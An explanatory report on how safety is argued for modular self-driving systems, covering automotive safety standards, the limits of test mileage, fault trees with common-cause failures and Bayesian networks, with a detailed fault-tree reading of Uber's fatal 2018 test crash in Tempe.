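# Safety assurance of modular self-driving systems: fault trees, subsystem error rates and the argument for the whole

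## The parts of a self-driving system and how engineers analyse their failures

A modular self-driving system is a chain of parts that engineers build and test separately. Sensors collect camera images, laser echoes and radar returns. Perception software turns that data into a list of objects with positions, speeds and classes. Prediction software estimates where each object will be a few seconds later. A planner uses the object list and these predictions to choose the car's path and speed, and a controller converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. The hardware and software together form an automated driving system if they do the entire driving task within stated limits. The system's operational design domain is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive.

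Perception makes safety hard to show. It usually consists of neural networks trained on labelled examples to detect people, cars and cyclists, and no such network finds every pedestrian. But engineers can measure how often perception fails, and because the system is divided into separate modules, they can measure the other parts too. They then combine these failure rates, taking backups and fallbacks into account, to argue that the whole vehicle is safe enough.

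*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW argued for the safety of its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as expected harm, meaning how often something bad happens, weighted by how bad it is. By this definition, a car can be safe even if its detector misses some people, provided those misses rarely lead to collisions. How rare those collisions must be depends on the risk acceptance criterion, which is the level of remaining risk that a developer or regulator has decided to accept.

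### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second, when a man steps into its lane 40 metres ahead. With firm braking (7 m/s²), it needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves 26 metres, a little under two seconds of travel, for everything that has to happen before the brakes take effect.

The man must first appear in the raw sensor data. A camera records the light he reflects, lidar times laser pulses that bounce off him, and radar does much the same with radio waves. A sensor can fail or become disconnected. It can also work properly but return little useful data, because low sun floods the lens or a wet black coat absorbs the laser light. Engineers express breakdowns as failures per hour, and weak data as lost range or as noise in centimetres. The car also has to measure its own motion. Werling and colleagues point out, for example,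 that a reliable speed measurement depends on an estimate of the wheel diameters, which is still rough just after the car starts.

Perception then has to report the man soon enough, and a failure to do so is a miss (a false negative). In one of their examples, Werling and colleagues count a pedestrian as missed when a sensor fails to detect him early enough for the car to come to a full stop, so at 50 km/h a detection at ten metres would still be a miss. Their miss rate is therefore a share of encounters. Developers of detectors more often quote a share of single camera frames, which is hard to convert into a share of encounters. If frames were independent, a detector that overlooks a pedestrian in 5% of frames would overlook him in ten consecutive frames about once in ten trillion encounters. That figure is not credible, because the coat that hid him in one frame still hides him in the next.

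The opposite error is a ghost (a false positive), where perception reports an object that isn't there. Ghosts can't be measured as a fraction of real pedestrians, so engineers usually report them per hour or per kilometre. A ghost can make the car brake unnecessarily, which the driver behind may not expect. A detector gives each candidate object a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more ghosts.

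A timely detection can still put the pedestrian metres from his true position. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement that the system detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with an error of at most 1 m along the road. Sideways errors matter too, since half a metre can be the difference between a pedestrian in the lane and one still on the kerb. If there is a delay of half a second between light reaching the sensor and an object appearing on the list, it uses up seven of the 26 metres.

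The prediction module forecasts whether the pedestrian will keep walking. Engineers commonly measure its error as the distance between his predicted and actual positions after a fixed time, such as three seconds. This error can be low on average over many pedestrians even if the module makes the mistake that matters most here, which is to predict with high confidence that he will stop when he does not. The planner can produce a bad manoeuvre even from a perfect object list, such as braking too gently or swerving into the next lane. Planning errors are hard to count because someone has to decide what the right manoeuvre would have been, so engineers often count proxies instead, such as gaps that are too small or collisions in simulation. Control error is the difference between the commanded path and the driven one, in metres for position or metres per second for speed. Brake failure is measured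 as an ordinary hardware failure rate, per hour or per demand.

### Faults and performance insufficiencies

The car may hit the man because of a fault, which is a defect or breakdown in hardware or software, such as a dead camera or a bug that discards every tenth message. It may also hit him because of a performance insufficiency, which is a limit of a part that works as its developers built it. For example, the detector may have no fault but still not recognise a man carrying a sheet of plywood.

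The car can easily detect a dead camera because images stop arriving, and it can respond with a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping or pulling over because it cannot continue. A missed object may leave no trace, because the object list looks like the list for an empty road and contains nothing that would make the car slow down.

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as ISO 21448, covers this second kind of problem. Its introduction acknowledges that such insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but the standard treats them separately because they need different measures. Engineers repair faults, whereas the standard's options for insufficiencies include changing the system, restricting the function (for instance, to daylight) and handing authority back to a driver.

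An insufficiency causes harm only in certain circumstances. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, German Aerospace Center, 2023) uses a winter example to illustrate the sequence in ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The system is poor at recognising what the truck ahead is carrying, which is the insufficiency. Plates of ice lie on the truck's roof, which is the triggering condition. Together they produce hazardous behaviour, in that the car does not increase its distance from the truck. The short distance is a hazard, but it leads to injury only in a scenario where the ice slides off. The falling ice can then trigger a second insufficiency, a poor evasive manoeuvre, and the car swerves into a vehicle in the next lane. To quantify the risk, an engineer therefore needs to know how often the trigger occurs as well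 as how good the detector is.

### What the three standards cover

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is the standard for faults. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) describes it as voluntary and as the first comprehensive standard of its kind for vehicle electronics. It covers random hardware failures, such as a burnt-out chip, and systematic failures, such as a design error in every car of the series. Engineers list the ways a function could malfunction and rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from no injury (S0) to probable death (S3). Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could hurt someone. Controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it would be for a driver to prevent the harm.

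The ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The highest rating on all three scales gives ASIL D, and each step down on a scale generally lowers the result by one level, through C and B to A. The rating below A is QM, for quality management, where ordinary good engineering is enough. Loss of braking on all wheels is a typical ASIL D hazard. The level determines which requirements of the standard apply to the parts involved. It describes the rigour of the work, so building a detector to ASIL D does not guarantee a particular miss rate. The standard also lets engineers split a requirement between redundant parts. For example, two sufficiently independent parts at ASIL A can jointly meet an ASIL B requirement.

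Controllability assumes there is a driver. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a lane-keeping assistant. No driver could hold the car against an extreme steering torque, so that hazard is rated ASIL D. A simple limiter on the steering force addresses it without any perception. A gentle drift out of the lane is easy to correct, so it is rated QM and needs only an acceptable failure rate, say one per 1,000 hours, which field tests can demonstrate. This division holds for Levels 0 to 2 of SAE International's driving automation scale, where a human supervises throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the system drives without constant supervision, so safety depends heavily on perception.

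A deeper criticism of ISO 26262 is that it requires engineers to resolve every error they find. This works for bugs, but not for a requirement such as detecting a pedestrian within 50 m to an accuracy of 1 m. Thorough testing will always find violations of that requirement, and better training can only make them rarer. The standard also takes the intended function as given. If nobody specified that the car should slow for potholes, driving fast into one does not count as a malfunction, so the analysis does not cover it.

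ISO 21448 fills much of this gap. It applies from Level 1 to Level 5 but excludes cyberattacks, faults covered by ISO 26262, and direct effects of the technology, such as eye damage from a lidar beam. Its verification clauses cover sensing, planning algorithms, actuation and the integrated system under separate headings. Putze notes that it treats severity and controllability as yes-or-no questions and leaves out exposure at that stage, without giving a general reason why this simplification should suffice. Instead of using ASILs, developers set an acceptance criterion, such as a positive risk balance, which means roughly that the system should do less harm on the road than the drivers it replaces. Werling and colleagues object that the standard recommends breaking such a criterion down into performance figures for the components but is vague about how to do it. They also find the separation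 from ISO 26262 burdensome, since two sets of documents about the same perception system have to be kept consistent.

The newest of the three is ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). (A PAS, or publicly available specification, ranks below a full standard.) It extends the other two to parts that use AI, mainly machine learning, and covers their hardware errors, systematic errors and insufficient outputs. Much of the document is about how to specify, collect, check and maintain the data from which a network learns. It does not cover hazard analysis, and ISO gives no detailed performance requirements because it considers the applications too varied and the technology too fast-moving. Werling and colleagues point out that a team using ISO/PAS 8800 therefore needs to have error-rate targets already, and that neither of the older documents explains how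 to derive them for a Level 3 car.

The division of labour will probably last. A draft of Part 8 for the next edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, still excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken.

### Why test driving alone is too slow

It would be simpler to ignore the parts, put the finished car on the road and count its failures. The trouble is the arithmetic of rare events. If a car fails with probability F in any given mile, it gets through n miles without failure with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than F, a developer needs so many failure-free miles that a car with rate F would have had at most a 5% chance of managing them:

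(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The car must drive about three times the target distance between failures without failing. Showing that it fails no more than once per million miles therefore takes about three million miles without a failure, and more if a failure occurs during the test.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers in the United States. Human drivers there had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one per 92 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The minimum is 3.9 million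 miles without a reported injury, based on a human rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash.

These figures are lower bounds because they assume that the cars never fail during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, since that precision requires roughly 96 deaths. The same fleet would need about 400 years to drive that far. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. At the time, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had completed about 1.3 million miles of automated driving.

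The formula has not changed since 2016, although fleet sizes have. Software updates make the problem worse, because after a substantial one it is unclear how many of the old miles still count. A contributor to the December 2025 mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* fairly objects that the calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car, and proposes asking how much driving adds to the confidence a developer already has. This helps only a little, because strong claims remain hard to prove and confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. Analysis of the parts is the obvious source of that prior confidence. Werling and colleagues, who call reliance on road mileage the "approval trap", draw the same lesson and look to nuclear power and aviation for alternatives.

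### From parts to the whole

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take each component in turn, list the ways it can fail, and trace what each failure does to the vehicle. For the lidar, one line of the worksheet might record that dirt on the window reduces the number of returns, so the system detects a pedestrian late and starts braking too late. The same line might list a cleaning jet and a dirt sensor as remedies. The term goes back to a 1949 US military standard, according to *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018). FMEA is thorough about single failures but weak on combinations, because each line of the worksheet starts with one part failing while the rest work.

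System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from commands. Engineers draw the system as a set of control loops and ask how each command could be unsafe. For example, the planner might not order braking when a pedestrian is in the lane, order it when the road is clear, order it too late, or release the brakes too soon. The engineers then look for causes, which may include parts that each meet their specifications but interact unsafely. In the process laid out by NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, engineers identify unsafe commands before assigning the ASIL rating and look for causes afterwards, alongside FMEA. STPA does not produce probabilities. Brewer and colleagues applied it to automated lane centring, along with FMEA and a third technique, the hazard and operability study, and found that the ASIL of some hazards depends on the level of automation.

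A fault tree runs the other way from FMEA, from an unwanted event downwards to its basic causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The unwanted event stands at the top, and below it logic gates connect it to its causes. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of its inputs occurs, an AND gate only if all of them do. For independent inputs A and B the formulas are:

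- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B), which is very nearly P(A) + P(B) when both are small

In this example, the top event is "does not brake for a pedestrian in the lane", and the figures are invented. In each encounter, the brakes fail with probability 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million), the planner errs with probability 10⁻⁶, and the camera and lidar each miss the pedestrian with probability 10⁻³. The car brakes if either sensor reports someone, so the camera and lidar form two channels, parallel routes from sensor to decision that can each trigger a reaction. Perception fails only if both miss, so an AND gate combines their probabilities to give 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, the same as the planner's error probability. An OR gate joins perception failure to planner and brake failures, giving a total of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one failure in 480,000 encounters.

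The multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent, and some conditions defeat both sensors at once, such as heavy spray or a parked van that hides the pedestrian until the last moment. Reliability engineers call such a condition a common cause. A simple way to include it is the beta factor, the share of each part's failures that affect all the parallel parts together. If the beta factor is 1% and each sensor's miss probability is 10⁻³, the probability of a shared miss is 10⁻⁵. The shared miss is a direct input to the OR gate because no second sensor can compensate for it.

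The table shows the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic causes sufficient to produce the top event, with an invented probability per encounter for each.

| Minimal cut set | All misses independent | 1% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Planner errs | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Camera misses and lidar misses, by coincidence | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.98 × 10⁻⁶ |
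| One common cause blinds both | none | 10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 × 10⁻⁶ |

A 1% overlap raises the failure rate nearly sixfold, to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in about 83,000 encounters, and the common cause accounts for more than four-fifths of that. A third sensor with the same blind spot would barely help, because it would nearly eliminate the coincidence term but leave the total at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Even if only one miss in a thousand were shared, the common cause would contribute as much as all the coincidences together. The result therefore depends mainly on the overlap between the sensors, which is also the hardest number in the tree to measure.

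If either sensor can trigger the brakes, a false detection by either one can cause unnecessary braking, so in a fault tree for that failure the AND gate becomes an OR gate. Voting is the usual compromise. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with camera, lidar and radar that brakes when at least two of the three detect a pedestrian, so that one sensor's miss or false detection cannot decide the outcome alone. In their invented sample of 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. From this they estimate miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002; the small additions keep a sensor with no recorded misses from counting as perfect. The vote then fails with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data.

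That saving depends on the three sensors failing independently, which the example assumes because they work on different physical principles. The 1,000 encounters cannot confirm this assumption. Even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in the sample, the rule of three times the interval would show only that joint misses occur in fewer than about 0.3% of encounters, a limit nearly 300 times the result. Slides from the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, list among the weaknesses of safety analysis methods the assumption that failures are independent, "which is not always true".

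Another limit of this kind of tree is that it treats events as either happening or not, so engineers must classify a position error of 80 cm or a delay of 300 ms as either acceptable or a failure. Bayesian networks, which link causes by conditional probabilities, are more flexible. The tree also gives only a probability per encounter. To turn that into risk, engineers need to know how often the hazard scenario (a type of traffic situation in which wrong behaviour by the vehicle can cause harm) occurs and how badly people are hurt when the vehicle behaves wrongly.

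Engineers gather all this into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians on city streets in daylight. Narrower claims about perception, planning and braking support it, and each of these rests on evidence such as test results, a fault tree or an FMEA. The safety case must also include its assumptions. For the car in the worked example, it would have to state that at most 1% of misses are shared, and justify that figure. ISO/PAS 8800 also relies on a safety case, which it calls an assurance argument. The standard devotes a clause to the argument's structure and an annex to an example, and provides for periodic re-evaluation once the cars are on the road.

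The people who write a safety case want its argument to succeed, which is a known weakness of the method. The Volpe Center lists confirmation bias among the problems of safety cases, and also notes that independent reviewers know the design less well than its authors do. It suggests that reviewers spend less effort checking whether the written argument is correct, and carry out their own hazard analysis to see whether the argument omits any causes.

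## Uber's fatal test crash in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by an autonomous vehicle, according to *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021). The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

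The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's logs. Its findings are in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report* gives more technical detail. Few such crashes have a comparable public record. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, updated in April 2026, lists only one other completed case, involving a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas.

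No part of the car had broken, and the system reported no sensor or software failure on the trip. The road was dry and the street lights were on. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), although radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. That was easily early enough to stop, so it was not a miss as Werling and colleagues use the term.

### The last 5.6 seconds

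The table combines the logged classifications with the path that the system predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane to the left |
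| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and driving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; the planner decides to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible; a one-second delay begins |
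| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator turns the wheel |

The car slowed slightly in the last seconds before the impact only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. The car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits, by a rough calculation from the logged speeds, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. By then the system had been tracking Herzberg for more than three seconds, and its latest prediction was that she was a bicycle that would travel along the next lane.

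### How a detected pedestrian got the wrong path

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object of class "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions. Herzberg's class changed so often that the software rarely had enough history to detect that she was crossing the road. When her class did stay the same for two readings in a row, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would follow the lane.

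The software never classified the victim as a pedestrian, and doing so would have helped only partly. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it might have predicted from her speed that she would cross the road if it had classified her as a pedestrian continuously.

These prediction errors were only a few metres, but that was enough to put the pedestrian in the wrong lane. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves about four metres in three seconds, so a prediction that they will stay still is wrong by that distance. The lanes on this road were 13.6 feet (about four metres) wide.

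Uber knew that people cross between junctions. Its operator training included jaywalking pedestrians, operators told investigators that they met them routinely, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019), the safety engineer Peter Ladkin, commenting on press coverage of the findings, found it hard to believe that the system had no category for such people. He argued that a decent hazard identification process would have caught both this gap and the lost tracks. Without the tracks, the software could not apply the obvious rule that an object on a collision course is dangerous whatever it is.

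The 2026 survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes the crash as a breakdown between perceiving and acting. This fits the log better than the account in *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a blog post on the agency's preliminary findings, which calls the crash a perception failure. The perception system did classify the pedestrian poorly, but its unstable labels would have done much less harm if the prediction software had kept her track when they changed. The NTSB likewise accepted that identifying objects is hard for any such system, and criticised Uber for not managing a limitation it should have expected.

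### Action suppression

The system finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. The software treated such cases as emergencies and held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system was supposed to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. The system did not alert the operator at the start of the delay.

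If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even when braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

Removing the delay alone would have changed little, because at 1.2 seconds the collision was already unavoidable within the limits and the rule against hard braking would have applied at once. Removing only that rule would have allowed hard braking 0.2 seconds before impact, which was far too late. Even with both removed, the slow build-up of braking would have left an impact speed of about 35 mph, by the same rough calculation. The car itself could brake much harder, averaging 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) in police tests on that road. At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop, and she was about 22 metres away. Because brakes take a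 fraction of a second to reach full force, the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

Uber added the delay because the car might otherwise brake hard for something that wasn't there. Ladkin partly defends this concern, because such braking can lead to rear-end collisions. The fleet's record gives the concern some support. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, 25 involved another vehicle running into the back of a test car, although the NTSB does not report how many followed unnecessary braking. A fallback can also injure people, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake to make a crash less severe, because that left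 the operator as the only protection.

### The disabled Volvo brakes

The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, a system that could recognise pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of a likely collision and brake automatically if the driver did not react. Uber and Volvo had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. They explained that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brake module could not prioritise conflicting commands.

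Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 runs because braking delayed it long enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

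These results are probably optimistic, because the model assumed ideal sensors and Volvo was testing its own product. They also exceed the system's stated abilities, which covered pedestrian collisions at up to 43 mph and a speed reduction of up to 28 mph. A car travelling at about 44 mph would still hit the pedestrian at about 16 mph after that reduction. But physical tests broadly support the results. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

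Engineers can have good reason to switch off one of two safety systems. Ladkin points out that leaving both running means analysing every interaction between them, which can be a huge task. He thought changing the radar frequencies would have been better, and Uber did so after the crash. The NTSB criticised Uber for disabling the factory system without replacing all of its abilities. The experimental car's emergency braking was in some respects less capable than that of the Volvo sold to the public.

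### The operator as a safety layer

The car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking was off and Uber's own was restricted, so Uber was relying on one person, the operator. Her job was to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake, and note unusual events on a tablet. Records from her phone account show that the phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and up about one second before it.

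An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash or reduced its severity. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car towards an officer in dark clothing holding a bicycle at the crash site, under the same lighting. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away.

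Research on automation predicts long inattention like this operator's. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as its failures become rarer, an effect known as automation complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. In a fault tree, failures of the automated system and its human backup are therefore not independent, because improving the automation can weaken the backup.

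Uber had evidence that its human backup was unreliable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found from camera footage that 18 operators had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Supervisors checked the footage only occasionally, usually after someone reported a possible violation, so the true number may have been higher. In autumn 2017, Uber nevertheless cut the crew of each car from two people, one watching the road and one recording events, to one. It said that the tablet had simplified the recording and that the change let it run more cars.

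### The fault tree

The NTSB did not publish a fault tree with its findings, but they are enough to draw one. The top event is that the car hits a pedestrian who crosses in front of it away from a junction. An AND gate joins three inputs, since any one of the three protections could have prevented the collision:

- Uber's system does not brake in time (OR gate).
  - Perception never reports the pedestrian.
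  - Perception reports her, but the system reacts too late (AND gate).
    - Prediction puts her in the car's path only at the last moment (AND gate): her class keeps changing, the software discards her track at each change, and it has no crossing goal for her.
    - The emergency response barely slows the car (OR gate): action suppression delays it, a rule forbids hard braking that would only soften the impact, or the braking builds up too slowly.
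- Volvo's emergency braking does not prevent the collision (OR gate): Uber has switched it off, or it is on and fails.
- Nobody in the car intervenes in time (AND gate): the operator looks away, and there is no second person watching the road.

This tree has eight minimal cut sets. One consists of four events: perception never reports the pedestrian, the Volvo braking system is off, the operator looks away and nobody else is watching. A safety analysis that counted only missed detections would focus on this set, which did not occur in the crash. The crash matches three larger sets of seven events each. All three contain the changing class, the discarded track, the missing crossing goal, the disabled Volvo braking system, the distracted operator and the empty passenger seat. They differ only in which restriction on emergency braking they include, and all three restrictions applied that night.

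Five of the seven events joined by AND gates were design or staffing decisions that held on every such trip, so each had a probability of one and did not make a collision less likely. Only the unstable classification and the operator's gaze varied. If perception failed to settle on a class in one of every 100 such crossings (an invented figure) and the operator was unavailable 34% of the time, about one crossing in 300 would end in a collision. The 34% is crude, since it comes from a single trip and many of the operator's glances away from the road were short enough for her to look up in time.

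How the tree combines the three prediction problems is a judgement, because the NTSB gives them together as the reason for the wrong path, and it is unclear whether solving just one would have been enough. The tree also leaves out time, although a wrong label that was harmless five seconds before impact was disastrous at two seconds. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to this crash, using the preliminary findings and news reports. They concluded that fault trees represent continuous and simultaneous events poorly and do not adequately show interactions between components. They preferred AcciMap, a diagram that links decisions at every level from equipment to government, and theirs contained 39 decisions, actions and events. It includes regulators and managers, whom the tree above omits, but it cannot be used to calculate the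 likelihood of another crash.

### Probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate mechanisms against automation complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

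Critics object that naming the operator first hides the engineering causes. The wording supports them, because the discarded tracks, action suppression and disabled brakes appear only in the analysis and findings, not in the statement itself. The NTSB stresses that it does not assign blame. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, as *What's my role?* (2024) recounts, and the operator was the only party they indicted, according to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024). *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) argues for shared liability because blaming her alone separates her conduct from that of everyone else involved. The NTSB's chair called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

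The NTSB's ranking of the causes is defensible as a description of who had the last good chance to prevent the death, but it is less useful as a guide to prevention. Every event in a minimal cut set is necessary, so the fault tree doesn't support ranking the operator above the others. Dismissing her would also have left the same software and staffing in place for Uber's 254 operators in Tempe.

### What Uber changed and what the NTSB recommended

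Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its software now kept an object's tracking history when the object's classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed action suppression, allowed the car to brake hard to make an impact less severe, and let braking build up four times as fast. The Volvo system stayed on. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the two systems' braking commands had an agreed order of priority. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

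Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the collision. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Uber ran the test itself, on a case its engineers already knew, with all the changes in place at once. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, though only at speeds up to 25 mph.

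The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system, and that Arizona require developers to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators. In letters sent on 11 December 2019 (NTSB, 2019), it also asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every developer testing an automated driving system on public roads. It wanted NHTSA to evaluate these documents continually and decide whether the planned safeguards, including operator monitoring, were appropriate. Self-assessment was voluntary at the time, and NHTSA published no evaluation of the results. Sixteen manufacturers and developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

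## Fault trees with perception errors in them

The fault tree for the Tempe crash has a single box for the changes in how the system classified the pedestrian. An ordinary fault tree can't show when the label switched or how long each error lasted.

Fault trees suit a part like a brake pump. It either works or doesn't, its failures have little to do with the camera's, and engineers can give it one failure rate that holds in most conditions. But a detector's errors come in degrees, depend on the scene and persist from frame to frame. Missing a stopped car for a tenth of a second does no harm if the detector then finds it, but missing it for three seconds can cause a crash.

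The simplest response is to keep the tree and add a leaf (a basic event) for the learned component. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for a camera-based emergency braking system. Its tree omits logic errors in the conventional software, in line with recommended practice, but includes a leaf for insufficient performance of the learned component, with a probability budget. Engineers set this budget from the top down, by deciding how often the whole function may fail and allotting part of that to the detector. This gives the detector's developers a target, but the leaf still treats insufficient performance as a yes-or-no event with one fixed probability.

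### Turning the tree into a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. BMW's engineers also use one, in the risk calculation for their traffic-jam system. Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, apply a general rule for converting a fault tree into such a network. Each basic event becomes a variable that keeps its probability, and each gate becomes a table. For a camera and a lidar, the tables are:

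| Camera | Lidar | Probability of failure, AND gate | Probability of failure, OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Detects | 0 | 0 |
| Misses | Detects | 0 | 1 |
| Detects | Misses | 0 | 1 |
| Misses | Misses | 1 | 1 |

Engineers calculate the overall failure probability by weighting each row by how likely it is and adding the results. If each sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the AND gate gives 10⁻⁶, as in the fault tree.

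The conversion is useful because engineers can then add what the tree could not hold. Suppose heavy spray is present in 1% of encounters, and each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians in spray and 0.05% otherwise (invented figures). Each still misses about one in 1,000 overall. With arrows from spray to both sensors, the probability that both miss is

0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁵,

which is 25 times the earlier result. The network also works backwards. If both sensors have missed someone, the probability that there was spray rises from 1% to 99%. A variable can have more than two states, such as sunny, cloudy, rainy and foggy, and the entries in a table can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

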